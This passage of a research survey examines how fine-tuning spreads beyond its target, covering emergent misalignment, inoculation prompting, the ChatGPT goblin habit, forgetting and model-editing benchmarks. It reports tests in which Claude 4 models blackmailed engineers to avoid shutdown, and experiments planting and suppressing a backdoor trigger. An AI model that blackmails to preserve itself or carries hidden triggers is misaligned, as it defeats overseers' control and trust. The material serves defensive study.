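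Schreiber and Goldstein found that some models learn most of a narrow task before their behavior changes much elsewhere. In the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point after 8 of 40 steps. A small amount of misalignment could have escaped detection, but stopping early clearly avoided most of it. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after models had learned about 39 percent of the task on average, and no model could learn 90 percent without becoming misaligned. The two-number example matches the medical result better than the coding one, because bad advice on other requests increases along with bad medical advice from the beginning.

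### Training only the narrow behavior

Kaczér and colleagues tested ways to let a model learn a narrow bad behavior without becoming broadly misaligned. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first for general questions and then for questions in the training domain. An ideal method would lower the first percentage and leave the second unchanged.

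| Safeguard during fine-tuning | Trained on bad medical advice | Trained on bad legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 / 51.7 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.2 / 8.7 |
| Adding an "evil" steering vector | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 |
| A system prompt that calls the assistant evil | 9.8 / 52.5 | 16.5 / 18.1 |
| Mixing in 5% selected chat data | 1.5 / 52.4 | 0.8 / 21.7 |

The KL penalty compares the new model with the original on the training data, so it also discourages the change the developer wants and can block harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, it reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three altered versions with ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1 percent with the penalty.

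Adding an "evil" vector during training is meant to supply the trait so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. It suppressed broad misalignment well but often suppressed the narrow behavior too. It also interfered with reinforcement learning. A three-billion-parameter model improved from 66 to 91 percent on math problems without the vector, but did not improve with a weak one and fell to 38 percent with a strong one.

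Mixing in chat data came closest to confining the change to the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary conversations, excluding refusals, that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Training on these examples directly penalizes the general solution, but selecting them requires training misaligned models first. After medical training with this method, about 11 percent of answers to general questions were incoherent, which is about the same as with no safeguard, while the KL penalty kept the rate under 1 percent. Each result comes from a single run, and the general questions did not resemble the training data, so they could miss misalignment that appears only on prompts resembling that data.

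Customers can't choose a checkpoint for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98 percent of the performance on the coding task.

### New behavior, lost ability or weaker refusal?

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training, but the loss of refusal training wasn't the main cause in a test by Wang and colleagues. When trained on wrong answers, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. The original good behavior is also easy to restore. After 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time, though Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can fail on prompts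 that resemble the harmful training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark that measures these possibilities separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misaligned behavior, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If a behavior's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, its shift is

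$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer now shows the behavior. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
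| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Much of the effect appears to be new behavior. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all shifted by about 0.2 without losing any measured capability, and both Gemma-3 models refused more often than before. Lost ability could account for part of Ministral's large shift. The exact split is unclear, partly because the benchmark excludes incoherent answers from the misalignment rates. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 25 percentage points, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

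The results for individual behaviors are also evidence against weaker refusal as the main explanation. For four of the behaviors, including dangerous content and abuse, a refusal counts as a good answer, so a model that only refuses less will score worse. For the other four (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), the benchmark ignores refusals. The average shift across the eight models is 0.17 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. Deception had the largest shift in most datasets, but the formula makes that change look larger than it is because models already deceived in 46 to 70 percent of answers before fine-tuning. From a starting rate of 60 percent, for example, Gemma-4-31B's deception shift of 0.425 would be a rise of 17 percentage points.

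Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The behavior of the two newest models in the table changed least, but this may not mean they are safer, because the fine-tuning method could adjust the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers.

### How much depends on the questions?

Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original experiment. The misalignment rate on those questions tracked the average shift well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but predicted much less well which behaviors had changed. Pairs of models with identical rates differed by a median of 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most, four times what sampling noise would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions,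 but their discrimination shift was 0.18. Models trained on one set of wrong math answers also had a rate of zero, but their deception shift was 0.31.

Some of this variation is predictable from the original model. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning, and these explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterward. Fine-tuning also moved the activations for training and test questions in similar directions, and the directions were more similar for test questions whose original activations overlapped more with those for the training data. But the pattern of harm across questions also depended on the training dataset.

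## Does training applied under one condition stay within that condition?

A behavior trained under one condition, such as a particular system prompt, can also appear under others, because training changes weights that the model uses under every condition. Developers often expect the behavior to stay where they trained it, but nothing guarantees that it will. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of behavior spreading beyond the training condition. In a milder case, a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality made several models talk about goblins.

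### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, much of it in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. The part of Nerdy's system prompt that OpenAI quotes includes an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" but doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

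OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with either word. That explains why the model used these words with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, and goblins also appeared in outputs without it.

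One way training can spread beyond its original condition is through generalization during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In a hypothetical example, mentions might rise from 1 percent of responses to 3 percent with the prompt, and from 0.01 percent to 0.03 percent without it. Training would produce this pattern if it added the same amount to the word's logit in both conditions, because adding a constant to the logit of a rare word multiplies its probability by a constant. The 78-fold difference is therefore not evidence that the change was contained, since it could come entirely from different starting rates. The proportional rise is good evidence for generalization, although OpenAI did not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

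The habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. If they fine-tune a model on answers that mention goblins, that training reinforces the habit under whatever conditions the answers cover. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words. GPT-5.5 did not have a Nerdy personality at launch, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

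The evidence for reuse is more circumstantial. The examples were in the data, but OpenAI did not report how much the habit would shrink without them. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the repair won't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking by retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppressed the words in Codex but didn't remove the tendency from the model's weights.

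### Alignment training that stayed too narrow

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. The good behavior it taught did not extend reliably to tests in which the models used tools.

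The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the tests. Each scenario gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. In another version, they generated the responses with an added system prompt, such as one stressing honesty, then deleted that prompt before training. Those responses more often discussed ethical reasons for the choice. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, without facing such temptations itself.

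| Training data | Size | Misaligned behavior on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on similar scenarios could nearly eliminate the tested behavior, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits, although its training data resembled the tests much less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

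Other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning improved behavior slightly further, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

Despite these successes, broad generalization is not routine. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

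### What makes a change spread?

The goblin habit and the blackmail tests involve different companies, models and behaviors, so comparing them can only suggest an answer. A word habit doesn't depend on judging the situation, so a higher logit for "goblin" can affect any conversation where a metaphor would fit. But a model has to recognize the situation to decline to blackmail someone, and it can learn to recognize the training scenarios without learning a principle that applies elsewhere.

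In a controlled comparison, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different sets of principles before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, so what a model learned earlier also affects how a change spreads.

The effect of training also depends on how much the examples differ from what the model would already do. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well in 78 percent of the tests. Filtered examples of its own good behavior were mostly responses it was already likely to give, which may be why training on them had so little effect. Responses generated with an extra prompt are less likely once the prompt is deleted, so training on them should change the weights more. This would explain the stronger effect on the tests, but not why advice carried over better to the audits.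 The content and variety of the examples probably matter more for that result.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Developers can also use a prompt to limit how much a model learns an unwanted trait. If the prompt makes the trait expected, training should change the weights less to produce it. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a method in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait, then leave it out when people use the model.

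In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English without that prompt, but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead kept the capitals out of unrelated answers, but not the Spanish. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, which also learned the capitals less well when trained with the Spanish instruction. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

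This follows from the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes up a desired token's logit by one minus the token's current probability. Suppose a Spanish token has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times smaller. Because the model can fit the Spanish text by following the instruction, training does less to make it speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are still improbable with the instruction, so the model still learns to use them.

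The experiments support this explanation. An irrelevant prompt, or one that mentioned code but no flaws in it, did not prevent emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. In another test, researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then helped keep the model from learning to speak Spanish in later training, but only because of the earlier training. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

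Kutasov and colleagues report the converse. They trained a model on well-behaved responses that followed a prompt telling it to stop at nothing. The prompt made good behavior less expected, and training reduced misalignment more than it did without the prompt.

To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset and showed it without the prompt.

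The method also worked against a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on a behavior. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure answers to prompts containing a trigger with 6,000 secure answers to prompts without one. They used a training prompt that described the assistant as evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment, even though the prompt didn't name the trigger. A prompt that just called the assistant evil was much less effective, presumably because it didn't describe when the behavior would occur.

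### Where inoculation leaks

An inoculated model still learns the trait, but the trait depends more on context, and other prompts can supply that context. Tan and colleagues inoculated models during training on insecure code and found that system prompts about writing code, which had not appeared in training, could still bring out broad misalignment.

The words used for inoculation can become a trigger. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after one form of inoculation, 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned when a user typed the English name of the trait. Replacing that name with a specially trained token reduced the rate to at most 8 percent. In one test on a Qwen model, it fell from 32 to 0.1 percent. But on an OLMo model, inoculation with the token preserved the behavior the researchers wanted in only 15 to 49 percent of answers, compared with about 50 percent with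 the English name.

Tying a behavior to a special token doesn't fully confine it to prompts containing that token either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied risky advice to a learned "quarantine" token. After fine-tuning, prompts with related wording, such as one telling the assistant it was in quarantine mode, brought the risky advice back without the token. The same prompts had no such effect before fine-tuning.

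Training the model on good behavior under other prompts can narrow the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), 5 percent of the training examples were free of the unwanted trait. Giving those examples varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt reduced average leakage. Varied prompts also worked somewhat better than a single neutral prompt, although the difference was uncertain for dangerous medical advice.

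The method also depends on finding a prompt that brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to do this for bad advice and broad misalignment, possibly because the original models refused. Of ten rewordings, the best asked the model to play a villainous adviser. Earlier research that the paper cites found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the trait, the better it tends to inoculate.

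### Why training on a new task erases old abilities

Training can also affect other conditions by making the model worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching the same task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

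The researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning and with different training settings. They then tested the models' older abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their older abilities. The difference was greatest for math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on the benchmarks.

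To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, which meant that many different output distributions were equally accurate. The table shows how well several measurements explained the loss of accuracy on clothing.

| Measurement | Share of variation explained |
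|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original outputs to the new ones, on the new task | 96% |
| KL divergence in the other direction, on the new task | 93% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 58% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Total size of the weight change | 34% |

The best predictor therefore needs no data from the old task, which is useful because a developer can't list everything a language model already does. The change in weights, weighted by Fisher information, was a much worse predictor, even though Fisher information approximates KL divergence for small changes. The changes here may have been too large for that approximation, or the version used may have been too rough.

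Reinforcement learning helps because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the original probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second and third are correct. Discarding the wrong answer and keeping the ratio between the correct ones gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$, the smallest possible for perfect accuracy. Training on supervised examples that always show the third answer would also give perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$.

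Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches this closest solution. Their proof is about the divergence in the second row of the table, but the divergence in the first row was a slightly better predictor.

Two other experiments suggest that the important difference is the answers used for training, not the algorithm. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to have the lowest possible divergence preserved old abilities better than reinforcement learning did. On science questions, training a language model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers as negative examples to training on supplied answers did not give the same benefit.

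KL divergence and forgetting are less closely related in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting with a curve based on KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. It also found cases where a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. Its divergence estimates used 100 examples, so noise may account for some of this. Both studies still found less forgetting with reinforcement learning.

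KL divergence barely changes when a rare word becomes a few times more common, so reinforcement learning can preserve a model's abilities well and still make it say "goblin" more often outside the condition it was trained under.

### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adapters limit forgetting by restricting the form of the weight change. LoRA writes the change to a matrix as $\Delta W=BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a down-projection in Llama 3 8B, $r=32$ means training about 590,000 numbers instead of 59 million. Any key perpendicular to all 32 rows of $A$ produces the same value as before. But training fits those rows to the new data without keeping them perpendicular to the keys of other inputs.

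Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, compared LoRA with a more selective method. They replaced one MLP block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots, each with its own key and value. Four lookup heads each select 32 slots for every token. Fine-tuning then changes only a few slots that the new data uses heavily and other text seldom uses. The score for slot $i$ is

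$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general text (1,000), and $n_i$ is the number of those that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1 percent of the current batch's slot use scores about 0.046 if nine background batches use it, and zero if all of them do. This scoring protects slots needed for general tasks such as grammar.

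Lin and colleagues taught a language model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test, fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent after LoRA and 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning, which changed only 500 memory slots at each step and learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used a different optimizer, which accounted for part of its smaller drop, but its score also fell least when all three methods used the same optimizer.

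The choice of slots matters, because updating every slot the new data used still caused severe forgetting. An update affects a text only if the text uses a changed slot. But each token uses many slots, so a long text has many chances to use a changed one, and the number of changed slots grows with each new fact.

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory already in place. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on GSM8K math problems. In the same paper, choosing memory slots by KL divergence improved retention when the new data gave only a weak training signal.

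## How are side effects measured, and what do the tests miss?

Researchers measure side effects by running the original model and the changed one on a sample of inputs and comparing the outputs. The score depends on which inputs they choose, which part of the output they compare and how they combine the results, so the common tests can give the same edit very different scores.

### Neighborhood prompts

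One record in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To measure specificity, it supplies ten prompts about other native speakers of French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes a prompt if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The probabilities in this example are made up:

| | French | English | German | Result |
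|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | pass |
| After edit A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | pass |
| After edit B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.70 | pass |
| After edit C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.02 | fail |

The test detects the new answer spreading to similar subjects, but it doesn't measure changes to any other token. Edit B passes even though it did the most damage. Lenient scoring rules like this one probably help explain why AlphaEdit's reported locality on CounterFact ranges from 16 to 69 percent.

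The top answer can also stay the same while its lead shrinks. Meng and colleagues found that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the correct object's average lead over the new one fell by more than a quarter, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, while the share of prompts passed fell only from 83 to 79 percent. A smaller lead matters because chat software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the top answer's probability falls from 90 to 60 percent, it still ranks first, but users get a different answer four times as often.

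The prompts also cover a narrow range. Three of the ten in the Darrieux record are about the same politician, François Bayrou, and none tests another fact about Darrieux, although such prompts are the hardest for gated editors.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the prompts harder by putting the edited fact before each one. For example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They call this version CounterFact+. The table shows the percentage of prompts that GPT-J passed after single edits. FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight can move.

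| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also did worse on the harder prompts, probably because the word "English" had just appeared. Only the gap between the unedited and edited models is therefore evidence of a side effect. For ROME, that gap grew from 4 points to 30. The method that looked best also changed, from MEMIT on the original prompts to FT-L on the harder ones.

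The added sentence matters because it contains the edited subject's name. The name's key triggers the whole edit, as the calculation for a single weight matrix shows, and attention can carry the result into the next sentence. In one example, an edit made GPT-2 Medium place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". This test condition is realistic because an ordinary conversation about an edited subject will usually mention its name.

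### Unrelated questions

ZsRE pairs each edit with an unrelated question. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the edit is about which continent Mount Andrews is on, and the unrelated question is which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to. The reference answer to the unrelated question is "EastEnders".

A common way to score the answer is to check it token by token, giving the model the correct earlier tokens each time. Suppose the answer has two tokens, "East" and "Enders". If the edited model predicts "Coronation" first, it gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "East", and the model predicts "Enders". The answer scores 50 percent, even though the model would have named a different soap opera if it had generated the whole answer itself.

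Questions this far from the edit seldom reveal damage. The table shows the specificity that Meng and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL on both datasets. KnowledgeEditor, like MEND, trains a network to calculate edits.

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

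KnowledgeEditor scores lowest on CounterFact and highest on ZsRE, where it appears to have improved the model slightly. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

The low starting score is part of the problem, because an edit can lower the score only by changing answers that were correct. If an edit made a random fifth of all answers wrong, the ZsRE score would fall by only about five points, and a few answers that became correct by chance could hide even that drop.

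It is also unclear how much of the starting score reflects knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of these questions and had another language model judge the answers. Only about 33 percent agreed with the dataset. When the test supplied the earlier tokens of the reference answer, the model predicted 40.6 percent of the tokens on questions it had answered correctly, barely more than the 37.6 percent on questions it had answered wrong.

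Liu and colleagues attribute this to fluency. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. An edit could erase the fact but not this tendency, and the token score would barely change. Requiring the whole answer to match doesn't help either. Even on questions the model could answer, its predictions matched every token of the reference answer only 0.5 percent of the time, partly because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

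It is better to compare the edited model's output with the original model's. Jeong and colleagues count a token as preserved if the edited model's top choice is the same as before the edit, whether or not it is correct. The score starts at 100, so it has plenty of room to fall. However, their test still gives the model the earlier tokens of the reference answer.

### KL divergence and perplexity

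KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it would detect the rise in the probability of "German" in the example above. But a question can have too many possible answers to compute the divergence over all of them, so Mitchell and colleagues compute it only at the tokens of the reference answer and take the average.

For "EastEnders", suppose an edit lowers the probability of "East" from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises all the other tokens in proportion. The divergence at that position is

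$$0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.25}+0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.75}\approx0.144.$$

If the prediction after "East" is unchanged, the second position contributes zero, and the question scores 0.072. A longer answer with an unchanged ending would score lower, although the damage is the same. Liu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the divergence once, at the last token of the question, but this misses changes later in the answer.

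The measured side effects can depend as much on where in the text they are measured as on which editor is used. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, Jeong and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.135 inside unrelated prompts and 1.126 at their answers. Measuring only the prompts would have underestimated the change in the answers by a factor of eight.

Averages also don't show how the damage is distributed. Jeong and colleagues calculated the divergence among tokens other than the edited answer, on the edited prompts and their paraphrases. With KLOD, the median was 0.17, the mean 0.36 and the 99th percentile 3.12, so a few prompts changed about 18 times as much as a typical one. With LocFT-BF, the median was 8.4 and the 99th percentile 16.7, so nearly every prompt changed a great deal. These prompts are in scope, so the numbers don't measure side effects directly, but the same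 breakdown would be useful for unrelated inputs.

Published KL divergences can be hard to compare across papers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report 0.000018 for ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact+, which is too small to be the sum over tokens that their formula defines. On those prompts, the correct object's average lead fell from 0.11 to −0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to changes in probability, the average divergence must have been at least 0.026. Their software probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, which would make the real figure about 0.9. Comparisons within the paper still hold. ROME's divergence was five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, and MEMIT's was eleven times as large.

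*Perplexity* is cheaper to measure because it uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text. It is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the original model $p$ wrote the text, the expected rise in loss under the edited model $q$ is exactly the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

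Perplexity is good at detecting a general collapse, because a collapse affects most tokens. It can miss smaller changes. Text written by people doesn't follow the model's distribution, so the loss can fall on some tokens and rise on others, and these changes can cancel in the average. Rare damage also barely changes the average, as with KL divergence.

### General benchmarks

Benchmarks such as MMLU test whether a model can still do useful work, but they are a poor test of whether its other outputs stayed the same. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) points out that in earlier research on editing longer passages of text, no method moved Llama2-7B-Chat's MMLU accuracy by more than 1.2 percent. Every method looked harmless on MMLU, so the scores couldn't help anyone choose between them.

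They built a test that compares a model's free-form answers before and after a single edit. Its questions draw on related Wikipedia documents, random ones and unrelated facts. The table shows word overlap for Llama3-8B-Instruct on one of their two datasets. The first column compares the edited model's answers to the edited question with the new text, and the second compares its answers to other questions with the original model's answers. FT-UKE is their tuned version of fine-tuning.

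| Editor | Edited question: overlap with the new text | Other questions: overlap with the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 27 | 63 |
| MEMIT | 30 | 60 |
| ROME | 45 | 48 |
| FT-UKE | 100 | 50 |

After one edit, the wording of answers to other questions had changed a great deal. But a single different word early in an answer can change all the wording after it, and two correct answers can share few words, so this doesn't mean that half of the facts were wrong. A second score, based on meaning, was between 78 and 85 for these four methods. The unedited model scored 63 when its answers to the edited questions were compared with the new text, so that scale doesn't start near zero.

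Benchmark averages can miss serious damage. Jeong and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits with UltraEdit, a method that calculates weight changes in one step, without training. The average over five benchmarks fell only from 62.1 to 60.8, but on unrelated CounterFact prompts, just 6.4 percent of the predicted tokens were the same as before.

In steering, too, methods that preserved scores on the chosen benchmarks still harmed abilities outside them.

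### When the test supplies part of the answer

The ZsRE score supplies the model with the correct earlier tokens, a practice called *teacher forcing*. This is standard in training, but users have no correct answer to supply. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this and other testing practices inflate reported results.

Researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Each edit started from the original model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an average of 38.5 percent of the corrections worked when the model had to answer as it would for a user. Earlier papers had reported around 96 percent.

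Across three models, the average success rate on the new QAEdit questions was 95.6 percent under the usual test and 38.9 percent under realistic conditions. The rate also fell from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. The table orders their results so that each row adds one condition to those above it. The numbers are success rates in percent, and FT-M is a fine-tuning method that trains on the whole answer.

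| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| The model reads its own earlier tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The answer continues until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

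Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 8 points and WISE's by 25. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from the last change, which was to stop cutting the answer to the length of the correct one. The models then repeated themselves or went on to contradict the answer. One was supposed to say that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", and continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Llama-3-8b has no chat training, so some of this may happen because the model wasn't trained to stop after answering, not because the edit failed.

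The controlled comparisons measured whether edits worked, but the same testing practices can hide side effects. Suppose an edited model chooses the same token as the original 95 percent of the time under teacher forcing. If the disagreements are independent, a 20-token answer will be identical only about 36 percent of the time, because $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. In free generation, the first disagreement can also change the rest of the answer.

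Locality scores were generally lower in Yang and colleagues' realistic test than in the usual one. After a single QAEdit edit to Llama-3-8b, ROME's locality was 98 percent in the usual test and 92 percent in the realistic one, while FT-M's was 92 and 61 percent. After 1,000 successive edits, WISE's was 74 and 10 percent.

WISE was an exception. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, its locality was higher in the realistic test (91 percent) than in the usual one (62 percent). The added instruction may have kept its router from choosing the edited weights, which would also explain why only 2.7 percent of the edits still worked.

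### What can a random sample establish?

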